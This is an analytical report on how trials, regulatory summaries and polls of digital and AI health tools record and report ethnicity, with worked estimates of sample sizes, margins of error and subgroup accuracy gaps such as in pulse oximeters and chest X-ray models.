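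A study can lack results for an ethnic group for four reasons, and each needs a different remedy. If a report on a depression app gives no results for Asian patients, the team may have recruited none, and would have to change where and how it recruits. It may have recruited 40 but never asked about ethnicity, in which case it needs to add a question to its form and can recover the missing answers only by contacting the participants again. It may have asked but left the answers out of the paper, which a journal can fix by requiring a table. Or it may have reported the number of Asian participants without analysing their outcomes. Anyone with the data could do that analysis in an afternoon, although the confidence interval for 40 people would be wide. Auditors who work from published documents often cannot tell which of these happened.

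### How often trials of digital tools report ethnicity

Medical trials in general often omit participants' ethnicity. *Recruitment, retention and reporting of variables related to ethnic diversity* (2024), a review of reviews, describes an audit of 237 trials published in high-impact journals between 2014 and 2020. All but three reported participants' sex, while fewer than half reported race or ethnicity and fewer than 5% reported language.

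Digital trials mostly do worse. *Who gets included?* (Hall, Hall and colleagues, 2026) searched six databases for randomised trials of mental health treatments that ran partly or wholly online. Two other reviews cover depression. *Assessing Patient Adherence to and Engagement With Digital Interventions for Depression* (2023) looked at digital treatments of all kinds, and *Race, Ethnicity, and Other Cultural Background Factors in Trials* looked at internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment. *AI-enabled and comparator digital interventions for adolescent mental health (2020–2025)* covers tools for teenagers. The review closest to chatbots is *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance* (2026), which covers conversational AI that offers psychological support to people with cancer.

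| Studies reviewed | Number | Gave race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in high-impact journals | 237 | 115 (49%) |
| Remote mental health trials | 57 | 23 (40%) |
| Digital treatments for depression | 82 | 23 (28%) |
| Internet therapy for depression | 62 | 17 (27%, race only) |
| Digital and AI tools for adolescents | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| Conversational AI for people with cancer | 24 | 4 (17%) |

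The 40% figure makes remote trials look better than they are, because Hall and colleagues excluded trials that gave no demographic data or reflections on representation. All 57 of the trials they included reported age and gender, as would be expected after this exclusion.

Overall, 27% of the internet therapy papers reported participants' race, but the share varied by country. Fifteen of the 17 American papers reported it, compared with two of the 45 from elsewhere. None of the 12 German papers did, probably because the researchers never asked. Recording race is routine in American research and unusual in much of Europe. The papers give no race for 13,587 of the 17,210 people in these trials. If the teams never asked, no reporting rule can recover the information.

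In the United States, data on trial participants' race and ethnicity often exist but are missing from published papers. Since 2017, trial teams have had to submit these data along with their results to the public trial registry. *Assessing Patient Adherence to and Engagement With Digital Interventions for Depression* cites an analysis in which only 62.4% of trials also included the data in their papers. For the rest, an auditor could find the data in the registry with little effort.

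### How many minority participants the trials enrol

Digital therapeutics are programs meant to treat a disease, such as an app that delivers therapy for insomnia. In December 2021, Adu-Brimpong, Pugh and colleagues took the products listed by an American industry association and found 15 randomised trials of 13 products, with a median of 252 participants (*Examining Diversity in Digital Therapeutics Clinical Trials*, 2023). Fourteen of the 15 trials reported race. The Black share of participants was below the national share in nine of those 14, and the Asian share was below it in 11. Only seven trials reported Hispanic ethnicity, and the Hispanic share was below the national share in all seven.

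Adu-Brimpong and colleagues counted any shortfall, however small, although small trials can easily fall short by chance. One of their trials had 26 participants. About one in five trials of that size would include no Asian participants even if they recruited at random from the US population. Pooling the trials avoids this problem. Across the trials in their tables, about 340 of 4,550 participants (7.5%) were Black, compared with 13.4% of the population. A third of those 340 came from a single trial of a program for substance use. In the largest trial, of the insomnia program Sleepio, 19 of 1,711 participants were Black.

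For Britain the best figures come from Hall and colleagues, who found five UK trials that gave ethnicity and compared them with national statistics:

| Ethnic group | Participants | Share of participants | Share of UK population |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,011 | 85.4% | 81.7% |
| Asian | 60 | 2.5% | 9.3% |
| Black | 18 | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| Mixed or multiple | 64 | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Other | 72 | 3.1% | 2.1% |
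| Missing | 130 | 5.5% | |

White participants were only slightly overrepresented, but the trials had barely a quarter of the Asian participants and a fifth of the Black participants that a sample matching the population would have had. Missing data cannot explain this shortfall. Even if all 130 people of unknown ethnicity were Asian or Black, the trials would have had 208 participants from those groups, compared with about 313 in a proportional sample. Lower need is also an unlikely explanation, because common mental health conditions looked similarly frequent across ethnic groups in the English survey Bell used. However, a single trial, with children and adolescents, supplied more than half of the 2,355 participants, so the table depends heavily on where one team recruited.

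The five trials included 18 Black participants, an average of fewer than four per trial, or about two in each arm. They had 214 minority participants in total, including those of mixed and other ethnicity. That is less than half of the 500 or more that one trial would need to detect a benefit half as large, and the five trials tested different treatments for different conditions.

The review's US figures are less clear. In 12 US trials, 73.9% of participants were White, compared with 61.6% of the population, and Hall and colleagues conclude that White people were overrepresented. Black participants made up 10.6%, close to the 12.4% in the population. Most of the difference comes from people of multiple ethnicities, who were 2.6% of participants and 10.2% of the population. Their share of the population rose sharply in the 2020 census, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it asked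 about race and coded the answers, so a trial with an ordinary tick-box form would record a lower share whoever took part. The comparison also has no category for Hispanic people, the largest US minority. Hall and colleagues advise reading their comparisons for direction only, but for some US groups even the direction is uncertain.

A large total number of participants does not by itself solve the problem. *Indicators of retention in remote digital health studies* (2020) combined data from eight app-based studies, with 109,914 participants in total. In the median study, 3.5% of participants were Black and 8.2% were Hispanic, far below the national shares of 13.4% and 18.5% that Adu-Brimpong and colleagues use. If 3.5% of the whole pool were Black, that would be nearly 4,000 people, enough for precise estimates if they had all taken part in one trial. But these were eight separate studies,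 several of them open to anyone with a phone.

Bakhti (2025), in *Exploring Engagement With and Effectiveness of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, searched three databases for studies comparing how people under 25 from different ethnic groups use and benefit from digital mental health tools. Only seven of 67 candidates qualified. Some of the others were excluded for age or subject, so this proportion does not measure how often studies report on ethnicity, but seven studies in five years is still few. One tested an app on 14 American teenagers, of whom two were Asian, two Black and one of mixed race. Another, in Australian schools, included about 19 Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander pupils among 235. Both had too few minority participants for a proper comparison. Bakhti gives a total of 1,853 participants, but five of the seven studies already add up to 2,096, so either the total is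 wrong or some studies counted only part of their sample.

One of the seven, a Canadian trial of an online therapy platform, succeeded in recruiting students from ethnic minorities. Only a fifth of its 160 participants were White, and South Asian students were the largest group, at 27.7%. Where a trial recruits can matter more than any special effort to recruit minorities. But 44 South Asian students split between two arms are too few to give a useful separate estimate for this group.

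### AI devices cleared in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the AI-enabled medical devices it has allowed on the market and publishes a summary of the evidence for most of them. About three quarters are radiology software and few are chatbots, but the list lets auditors check almost a whole industry instead of only the companies that published in journals. Most makers use a route called 510(k), which requires them to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not always require a new study in patients.

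For *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) read the summaries of 692 devices from 1995 to 2023 and found the race or ethnicity of tested or intended users in 25. This is the source of the often-quoted figure that only 3.6% of AI devices reported race. The paper's discussion section gives the proportion as 14.5%, without explanation. That number looks like a mistake, since 25 out of 692 is 3.6%.

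Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 devices from the same period, almost certainly nearly the same ones. They found demographic characteristics in 31 summaries, whereas Muralidharan and colleagues had found demographic data in 153. The two teams probably meant different things by demographic data. Lin and colleagues sorted all 31 summaries by the share of minority participants, so all 31 must have given some information on race or ethnicity. Of Muralidharan's 153, 134 gave age and only 25 gave race or ethnicity. Lin's 31 should therefore be compared with Muralidharan's 25, and on that reading the two counts are close.

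Among Lin's 31 devices, minority participants made up less than a fifth of the sample in 13, between a fifth and a half in nine, and more than half in nine. These shares are respectable, but they are weak evidence about the other 660 devices, because a company with a diverse sample has more reason to describe it. Seventeen summaries, or 2.5% of all devices, compared performance by race or ethnicity. Where the summaries gave a sample size, the median was 300. If a fifth of those 300 patients belonged to minorities and a third of the minority patients had the disease, an estimate of how often the device detects it in minority patients would rest on 20 cases.

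Reporting of race and ethnicity has improved, but most summaries of newly authorised devices still omit it. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found race or ethnicity in the summaries of 26 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (15.5%), and sex in 73. They compare this with the earlier 3.6%, though only roughly, because different teams did the counting and the older figure goes back to 1995. Lin and colleagues saw a similar change within one dataset, where 2.5% of summaries before 2021 included any check for bias by sex, age, race or another characteristic, compared with 19.3% from 2021 onwards.

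Some AI devices have no results by ethnicity because nobody ran a clinical study. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, checked 903 devices listed by the end of August 2024. The documents described a clinical performance study for 505 devices, stated that none had been done for 218, and did not mention one either way for the remaining 180. A rule forcing companies to publish results by ethnicity would do nothing for the 218 until those companies ran a study. For the 180, a regulator could find out whether a study was done by asking.

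Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for registered trials of every AI medical device authorised up to December 2025. They found trials for 34 devices, and three of those trials had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Nine of the 34 trials had under 100 participants, 16 had between 100 and 500, and nine had more than 500. Only three of the 34 reported results by race or ethnicity, and none reported them by language.

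These numbers are probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through registration numbers in FDA documents, so they would have missed trials that companies left out of those documents or ran after authorisation. At least ten of the 34 trials had neither posted results nor published a paper, so they could not yet have reported results for any group. Even so, only three trials reported results by race, among more than 1,300 products, and correcting for both problems would be unlikely to make that number large.

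Findings in Europe are similar, at least for eye-imaging software. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) identified 36 such products, of which the EU had approved 35. Seven had no published evidence of performance. The review found 192 datasets for the rest, of which 21% recorded ethnicity and about half recorded age or sex.

### Counts without results in radiology

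Journal articles contain more detail than regulatory summaries. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) collected 545 studies that tested commercial radiology products on patients. Researchers reported the number of patients by sex, age or race in 392 of these studies, but they reported both the number of patients and the product's performance for the same subgroup in only 77.

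The drop is steeper for race or ethnicity. Forty-five studies reported how many patients were in each group, and eight of those also reported performance by group. In the other 37, the researchers had the patients' race and the product's answers but either did not combine them or left out the result. This is the easiest of the four problems to solve. Walston and colleagues also found 27 studies that reported performance by age group without saying how many patients were in each group, so readers cannot work out a confidence interval.

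Reporting of subgroup results did not clearly improve with time, and Walston and colleagues found no sign that manufacturer-funded studies were more or less likely to report them. The odds ratio for company funding was 1.01, but its interval ran from 0.49 to 1.92, so the odds of reporting could be about half as high or nearly twice as high with company funding.

Walston and colleagues also calculated how badly a product could perform in a subgroup without anyone noticing from the overall figure. If the overall detection rate, or sensitivity, is S and a subgroup supplies a share x of the patients with the disease, the lowest possible sensitivity in the subgroup is

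1 − (1 − S)/x

because in the worst case every missed patient belongs to the subgroup. The chest X-ray product Lunit Insight CXR had an average sensitivity of 84% across 27 studies. Women made up 47% of patients, so sensitivity among women could be as low as 66%. Asian patients made up about 14% of a typical dataset. Out of 100 patients with the disease, the product would miss 16 and about 14 would be Asian, so it could in principle miss every Asian patient and still reach 84%.

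This is implausible, and the worst case for women is also unlikely. But the calculation quantifies the uncertainty left by a missing subgroup result, which is the most an audit can do.

### Where studies lose minority participants

A study can end with few minority participants because of modest losses at several stages. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of people with depression, and that at each of four stages 80% of minority candidates and 90% of majority candidates continue. By the end, 41% of the minority candidates and 66% of the majority candidates remain, and the minority share has fallen from 10% to 6.5%. To find out where the losses occur, researchers would need to publish the number of people at each stage by ethnicity. The audits mostly have starting or final totals, so the evidence about individual stages is patchy.

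Hall and colleagues found that 40 of the 57 remote trials recruited participants remotely, through social media, online platforms or health records. This works when distance is the barrier. In five Australian trials, 30% of participants lived in rural areas, compared with 13.5% of the population. Remote recruitment may work less well for people who join things because someone they trust recommends them, as South Asian forum users told Heapy and colleagues they do. In three trials, the researchers blamed stigma or poor knowledge of mental health for their trouble recruiting. Audits cannot include people who saw an advertisement and ignored it, so the size of this loss is unknown.

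Twenty-nine of Hall's 57 trials required people to have some form of digital access to take part, typically a computer, smartphone or tablet with a stable connection. Some required a particular make of phone, a certain internet speed or a regularly used email address. *An assessment of the informativeness of clinical trials in digital mental health* (2025) found that some trials lent people phones or paid for internet access, but most expected participants to have their own connection. Most trials in high-income countries also excluded people who did not speak English. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, trials of AI devices often did the same, particularly in neurology.

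Researchers have reasons for these exclusion rules. A person without a phone cannot use an app, and a symptom questionnaire that nobody has checked in Bengali may give unreliable scores. The exclusions do little harm if researchers want to know whether the app helps people who use it, but a lot if they want to know whether it narrows a gap in care, because the rules remove many of the people who get less care. A company that later translates its English chatbot has no trial evidence for the new users.

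A trial can exclude people without any rule that mentions them. In the BRIDGE trial, two US health systems offered patients cancer genetic services through a chatbot or through ordinary appointments, and the researchers prepared the procedures in both Spanish and English. But *Uptake of Cancer Genetic Services for Chatbot vs Standard-of-Care Delivery Models* reports that few Spanish-speaking patients met the criteria or completed the services. The researchers used electronic health records to find eligible patients, and their earlier analysis had shown that this introduced bias. One plausible reason is that people usually qualify for such testing through a family history of cancer, which software can find only if staff have entered it in the record. Participants also needed a primary care visit in the past three years and access to the online patient portal. Translating the chatbot could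 not help patients who were never identified as eligible.

Eight of Hall's 57 trials reported high dropout, which researchers linked to confusion, lack of support and difficulty with the technology, and in some trials to age, education or social support. Only seven trials considered participants' digital skills, usually through a questionnaire, and one gave practical help, such as showing people how to check their connection. The 109,914 participants in the eight app-based studies were active for fewer than eight days each on average, or about 850,000 days in total. If minority participants leave sooner, auditors who rely on baseline tables will overestimate how much evidence there is about them. Hall and colleagues could not check whether they do, because they had ethnicity only for the people who started.

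The minority participants who get through every stage may also be unrepresentative of their group. According to Hall, 85% of participants in four UK trials had continued their education beyond the compulsory level, compared with 34% of the population. In the three digital therapeutics trials that reported insurance status, every participant had private insurance, which excludes low-income patients on public programmes. Both audits counted ethnicity and education separately, so they don't show whether the few Black participants were mostly graduates.

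## Surveys of who uses AI for health

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health never join a trial, so audits of trials miss them, but opinion polls reach more of them. In 2026 several American organisations asked adults whether they use AI for health, and published some of the answers by race and ethnicity. These polls measure use, and sometimes trust and motives, but they cannot show whether anyone became healthier.

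### Use by ethnic group in the United States

KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March, with a margin of error of plus or minus 3 percentage points. In the past year, 32% had used AI for health information or advice, including 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. Among Black adults, 21% had used it for mental health, compared with 19% of Hispanic adults and 12% of White adults. KFF found no difference by race or ethnicity in use for physical health.

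The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed larger samples and gave a separate estimate for Asian adults. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI*, describe a survey of 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. They defined a "chatbot health user" as anyone who ever uses chatbots for at least one of eight reasons, such as diagnosing symptoms or understanding lab results, and 34% of adults met this definition. The breakdown by ethnic group comes from a chart of the June results, Pew Research Center's *Asian Americans and younger adults are among the most likely*.

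| Share of adults who | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots at all (Pew, February) | 46% | 49% | 49% | 70% |
| Ask them for medical advice (Pew, February) | 18% | 23% | 21% | 39% |
| Ask them for emotional support or advice (Pew, February) | 7% | 13% | 15% | 17% |
| Use them for at least one of eight health reasons (Pew, June) | 29% | 39% | 35% | 56% |
| Used AI for mental health in the past year (KFF, February–March) | 12% | 19% | 21% | – |

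White, Hispanic and Black adults are about equally likely to use chatbots, but use them for different things. By these figures, about 31% of Black chatbot users ask for emotional support or advice, compared with 15% of White users. Asian adults are much more likely than the other groups to use chatbots for medical advice, but also to search for information and do tasks at work, so their use for health seems to be part of a wider enthusiasm for the technology.

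The gap in using AI for emotional support may be wider among young people. The research company Surgo Health surveyed 1,340 Americans aged 13 to 24, according to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*. Education Week (2026) reports that 18% of Black youths and 6% of White youths use AI daily or weekly for emotional or mental health support. If about one in seven respondents was Black, the 18% is based on about 190 people and has a margin of error of at least 5 or 6 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

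NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 1,096 adults in October 2025 and found that 27% had used AI for health information at least once. Burke-Garcia's *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (2025) mentions deep differences by race but gives no figures. A sample of that size would include about 130 Black adults, with a margin of error of around 12 percentage points. NORC's newer *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the largest increases among people aged 45 and over and first-time users.

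Figures from different polls are hard to compare because question wording affects them more than sampling error does. In March, KFF found that 32% of adults had used AI for health in the past year. In May, it asked how often people use AI tools to find health information, with "occasionally" as one of the options, and 41% answered "never" (KFF's full table of results), leaving 59% who use them at least occasionally. Few people can have started in the ten weeks between the polls. It is therefore safe to compare ethnic groups only within a single poll.

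### How large the margins are

A poll's margin of error is half the width of its 95% confidence interval, and pollsters usually quote it for answers near 50%, where it is largest. The margin on a difference between two groups is larger than either group's own margin. In Pew's June survey, the ten-point difference between Hispanic and White adults has a margin of about 5 points, so it is very probably real. The six-point difference between Black and White adults has a margin of about 6 points, so it is borderline statistically significant.

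KFF published margins of error for the whole sample of its February–March poll, for political parties and for AI users, but not for ethnic groups. If the ethnic mix of respondents was the same as in its May poll, which used a similar design, the earlier poll included roughly 235 Black, 230 Hispanic and 730 White adults. The nine-point Black–White difference in using AI for mental health would then have a margin of about 7 points, and the seven-point Hispanic–White difference a margin of about 8. KFF, which has the actual numbers, describes both groups as more likely than White adults to use AI this way, but the Hispanic finding is especially uncertain. Pew's February survey is better evidence because it found the same pattern for emotional support in a sample almost four times as large.

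Small samples also weaken KFF's finding of no difference for physical health. With groups of this size, the survey would usually miss a true gap of five points between Black and White adults. KFF and Pew may be measuring the same modest gap with different precision.

### What oversampling buys

Pollsters can reduce these margins by oversampling small groups, then giving each of their answers less weight in the national total. In May, KFF polled 2,480 adults, choosing addresses and phone numbers to reach more Black and Hispanic people. Pew invited every Asian member of its panel to take the June survey.

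| Group | KFF, 7–31 May: respondents | Margin | Pew, 22–28 June: respondents | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,355 | ±3 | 1,920 | ±2.3 |
| Black | 435 | ±6 | 349 | ±5.9 |
| Hispanic | 420 | ±7 | 501 | ±4.8 |
| Asian | no separate estimate | | 540 | ±5.9 |
| Native American | no separate estimate | | no separate estimate | |

Black adults made up 12% of KFF's sample after weighting, so a proportional sample would have included about 300 of them, with a margin of error a little over 7 points. The extra 135 interviews reduced that margin by roughly one point. Hispanic adults made up 18% of the weighted sample, so a proportional sample would have included about 446 of them. KFF interviewed 420 even after trying to reach more, and presumably would have interviewed fewer without that effort.

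The number of interviews also overstates how precise a group's results are. KFF's margin of error is wider for Hispanic respondents than for Black respondents, although the two samples are nearly the same size, and Pew needed 540 Asian respondents to match the precision it got from 349 Black respondents. This happens because pollsters weight the answers, so when some kinds of people rarely respond, the few who do must stand in for many others and the estimate depends heavily on them. KFF's 420 Hispanic respondents gave about as much information as 200 people picked at random.

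Pew gained more from its effort. If about 6% of its respondents had been Asian, as in KFF's weighted sample, it would have had about 210 Asian respondents and a margin of error of 9 or 10 points. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 37% of Asian adults think chatbots do more to help than hurt people who use them for loneliness, while 25% think they do more to hurt. That 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points. With 210 respondents, the margin would have been about 15 points, and Pew could not have distinguished the difference from chance.

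Oversampling within an ordinary poll is impractical for the smallest groups. Asian adults were equivalent to about 150 people in KFF's May poll. Non-Hispanic adults who gave Native American as their only race were under half a percent, or at most a dozen people, and the margin of error for 12 respondents is at least 28 points. An ordinary national poll would need more than 50,000 interviews to measure this group as precisely as KFF measured Black adults, so pollsters would need to build a sample specifically for Native Americans. They would also have to decide whom to include, because 2% of KFF's weighted sample ticked "American Indian" when they could choose several races.

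### Whom the panels miss

Pew recruits its panel by post, from a list of addresses that covers an estimated 90 to 98% of the population. About 12% of the people it contacts answer the recruitment survey. Of those it invites to join, 74% agree, and 40% of those who joined were still active in June. Then 86% of the active members it invited completed the survey. Multiplying these four rates gives an overall response rate of 3%.

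A low response rate does not by itself make a poll wrong. Pollsters weight the answers to match census figures on age, education, ethnicity and other traits, and Pew and KFF also match how often people use the internet. But weighting can only correct for characteristics that pollsters measure. Nobody has an official count of health chatbot users, so researchers can't check the results for minority groups against one, as they could with Covid vaccination.

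Language is the clearest gap. KFF and Pew interview only in English and Spanish, and KFF conducted just 73 of its 2,480 May interviews in Spanish. Pew warns that its Asian estimates represent English speakers only. The finding that 56% of Asian adults use chatbots for health therefore leaves out people who speak only Mandarin or Vietnamese, and it is hard to guess which way this biases the figure. They may use chatbots less because they are older and less comfortable with the technology, or more because a chatbot answers in their language and their clinic does not.

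Pew's survey also excludes people in institutions such as nursing homes and prisons, and a list of postal addresses is unlikely to reach people without a stable home. Both pollsters interview some people by phone to reach those who are offline. KFF also calls or texts prepaid mobile numbers, partly to find more Black and Hispanic respondents. About a fifth of its May sample (503 people) was recruited this way.

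Panels that run entirely online exclude people without internet access, so they can overestimate how many people use chatbots. In 2025 the Health Foundation, a British charity, surveyed about 8,000 people through an online panel and interviewed by phone another 240 adults at risk of digital exclusion. Even if those 240 had been chosen at random, the margin of error for the whole group would be about 6 percentage points, and a separate estimate for its ethnic minority members would be very imprecise.

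### British polls

The most detailed recent British poll has no results by ethnicity. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports on an online survey of 2,093 UK adults by the polling company Focaldata from 24 to 30 March. Of these adults, 15% had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service, and 10% had used one for mental health support instead of seeing a trained professional. Among the 866 people who had used AI for health, a quarter gave long NHS waits as one of their top three reasons, and a quarter wanted an anonymous way to discuss their concerns.

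Those reasons resemble the barriers that minority patients describe in British interview studies, but the researchers neither weighted the sample by ethnicity nor broke down the results by it, as they did for characteristics such as age, gender and satisfaction with the NHS. They asked everyone whether AI would change how fairly health workers treat people of all ethnicities, and 35% expected an improvement, 16% expected a worsening and 39% expected no difference. The answers of minority respondents would be more informative, but a proportional sample of this size would include about 84 Black people, and the margin of error for their answers would be at least 11 points.

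A larger British survey could include more Black respondents than KFF's. The Youth Endowment Fund surveyed nearly 11,000 children aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales, and its report *AI and Teenagers* found that one in four had turned to AI chatbots for mental health support. Even if only 4% of the children were Black, that would be 440, about as many Black respondents as KFF had in May.

### Why the groups differ

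Ethnic groups differ in age, and young people use AI for mental health far more than older people do. In KFF's February–March poll, 28% of adults aged 18 to 29 did so, compared with 18% of those aged 30 to 49 and 8% of those aged 50 and over. In the United States, roughly 17% of White adults and 27% of Hispanic adults are under 30, and roughly 31% and 41% are between 30 and 49. If ethnicity made no difference within each age band, 14.5% of White adults and 17.5% of Hispanic adults would use AI for mental health. Age alone would then account for three points of the seven-point gap between the two groups.

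KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. It also notes that young adults and Hispanic adults are more likely to be uninsured. Unlike being young, lacking insurance is a disadvantage that the health system imposes, and it is one of the ways Hispanic Americans end up with less care. Adjusting for insurance therefore removes part of the disparity that chatbots are supposed to help with. A study of whether culture or stigma drives use should adjust for both age and insurance, but a study of whom the tools reach should also report the raw shares.

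Gottfried and colleagues adjusted for gender, age, income and education, and Asian adults still led in chatbot use. Age and education therefore don't fully explain their lead, at least among English speakers. KFF gives no adjusted figures for Black and Hispanic adults' use of AI for mental health, so it is unclear how much of that difference would remain after adjustment.

Greater trust in AI does not seem to explain the difference in use. In Pew's February survey, Black adults were about twice as likely as White adults to use chatbots for emotional support, yet 20% of Black adults and 21% of White adults expected AI to affect them positively over the next 20 years. These are group averages, and Black users may be more optimistic than Black non-users. KFF found a similar difference in the population as a whole, where 62% of those who had used AI for mental health trusted it at least a fair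 amount to give reliable information on the subject, compared with 16% of those who had not.

Some users turn to AI because they have trouble getting care. KFF asked people who had used AI for health about their major reasons:

- 65% wanted quick or immediate information or support.
- 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.
- 36% felt more comfortable looking up health topics in private.
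- 19% could not afford to see a provider, the same figure that the NAACP report gives.
- 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

Among people who use AI for health, 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000 gave cost as a major reason, and 38% of those under 30 gave lack of a provider or appointment. KFF did not publish these reasons by ethnicity. The closest evidence is a similar question in its May poll, asked of people who use social media for health. Having no regular provider, or being unable to afford one, was a major reason for 29% of Hispanic users, 23% of Black users and 12% of White users. If the same holds for AI, Hispanic and Black users are about twice as likely as White users to turn to it largely because they lack or cannot afford a regular provider, though for most of them this would still not be a major reason.

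### Whether higher use means a smaller gap

Some of this evidence suggests that the gap is closing. Groups that get less mental health care are using a free tool more than the majority does, as supporters of chatbots would expect. Many people also use AI as a step towards care. A late 2025 survey of more than 5,500 adults by the health care organisation West Health and the polling company Gallup found that over half of recent users consulted AI before or after seeing a doctor (West Health, 2026). Among people who had used AI for mental health, 42% told KFF that they later followed up with a mental health professional. Some of them might never have done so without first talking through the problem with a chatbot.

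The same figures could also mean that people are filling a gap in care with an unproven tool. If 42% followed up, more than half did not. In the West Health survey, Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a provider in the past 30 days because of AI advice, and 21% of British users in the King's College London poll had at some point decided against seeking professional advice for the same reason. In the youth survey, young people who faced discrimination, financial strain or little support from family or community were more likely to rely on AI for emotional support. On this reading, the share of Black adults using AI for mental health (21%) reflects how much care is missing. Most users (85%) were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers about mental health, but people can be satisfied with advice that doesn't help them.

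The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* describes AI as a tool, a bridge to support or a substitute for care, depending on the young person's circumstances. That is probably true of adults too, and the share who use AI in each way could differ by ethnicity. For physical health, convenience explains most use better than substitution does, since the heaviest users in Pew's June survey were graduates and people with high incomes, who tend to have doctors. Substitution is more plausible for mental health, where uninsured people have a high rate of use.

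Both readings predict a higher rate of use, so that rate cannot distinguish between them. The follow-up figure is more useful, but there is nothing to compare it with. Some people who did not follow up had worries too minor for a therapist, and some who did were probably already seeing one. The follow-up rate is also unavailable by ethnicity. Only 234 KFF respondents had used AI for mental health, and perhaps 35 to 50 of them were Black, so a rate for Black users would have a margin of error of at least 14 points. Reducing it to 5 points would require interviewing about 1,800 Black adults, over four times as many as KFF interviewed in May, and more still to make up for the precision lost in weighting.

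## Tests of the systems themselves across groups

Researchers can check whether AI health tools work equally well for the ethnic groups that use them without recruiting anyone. They can run a tool on stored records of patients whose diagnosis doctors already know and compare its accuracy by ethnic group, though the records often include few patients from each minority. They can also write a medical question, change only the patient's stated race, name, dialect or language, and see whether a language model's answer changes. Inventing patients this way costs almost nothing, but it can't show whether the advice would improve anyone's health.

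### Accuracy on stored patient records

The pulse oximeter contains no AI, but it illustrates a fault that shows up only when results are compared by race. The device clips onto a fingertip and shines light through it to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. A blood sample from an artery gives the true value, and hospitals often have both measurements for the same patient. If the sample shows too little oxygen but the clip gives a normal reading, doctors call it occult hypoxaemia.

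According to *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, Henry and colleagues found occult hypoxaemia in 3.6% of White patients, 6.2% of Black patients and 6.6% of Asian and American Indian patients. Their study covered 26,603 people in intensive care, of whom 92% were White, so the overall rate was about 3.8%. That rate alone would not have shown that the device missed low oxygen more often in some groups.

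Small studies could miss the fault even when testing for it. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* covers 18 retrospective studies, of which 17 reported some inaccuracy related to ethnicity. The exception had 194 patients, about 54 of them non-White. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, which found the fault in US veterans' hospitals, cites another study that found no significant difference in 19 Black adults. At Henry's rates, 19 people would include about one case whether or not the device worked worse for them. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* was large enough to detect a difference, with 1,061 children, 183 of them Black. The rate of occult hypoxaemia was 5.8% for White children (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.3) and 9.6% for Black children (6.3 to 14.5).

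It is still unclear how much harm the faulty readings did. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a meta-analysis, found insufficient evidence on clinical consequences for firm conclusions, although patients with undetected low oxygen generally fared worse than others.

For AI tools even the accuracy comparisons are scarce. Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, reviewed 27 studies and concluded that several systems for reading medical images perform worse for minority patients, particularly Black and Hispanic patients. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because only about six of the 27 studies seem to have compared an AI system's performance across ethnic groups, and two of those six tested systems that predict deaths from patient data instead of reading images.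 The rest of the 27 include general overviews of AI in radiology, a study of emergency department waiting times and a study of who gets prostate scans. One study the review cites as evidence of unequal performance, on breast ultrasound, has the phrase "racial and ethnic non-bias" in its title.

The best known of the six is Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' study of chest X-ray classifiers. The review gives no subgroup sizes for this or any other study, and no size for any difference, because too few studies reported enough detail to combine. Researchers in this field rarely report accuracy by race.

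A Canadian study from the same month has the figures that the review lacks. In *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, Nashnoush, D'Couto and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise obstructed airways from a chest X-ray, which normally takes a breathing test. They tested it on 708 patients at an Ontario hospital network who had had both an X-ray and a breathing test. The model detected 75% of cases among White patients (95% confidence interval 70 to 79) and 43% among Asian patients (29 to 56), so it missed cases more than twice as often among Asian patients.

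The result for Black patients was inconclusive. They had 107 examinations in the test set, probably from about two dozen people, since patients averaged between four and five examinations each. The researchers made 54 comparisons by sex, age and ethnicity. Thirteen showed significant differences after correction for multiple testing. The other 41 were inconclusive, because the researchers could not confirm in any of the 54 that two groups' results were equal within the margin they had chosen.

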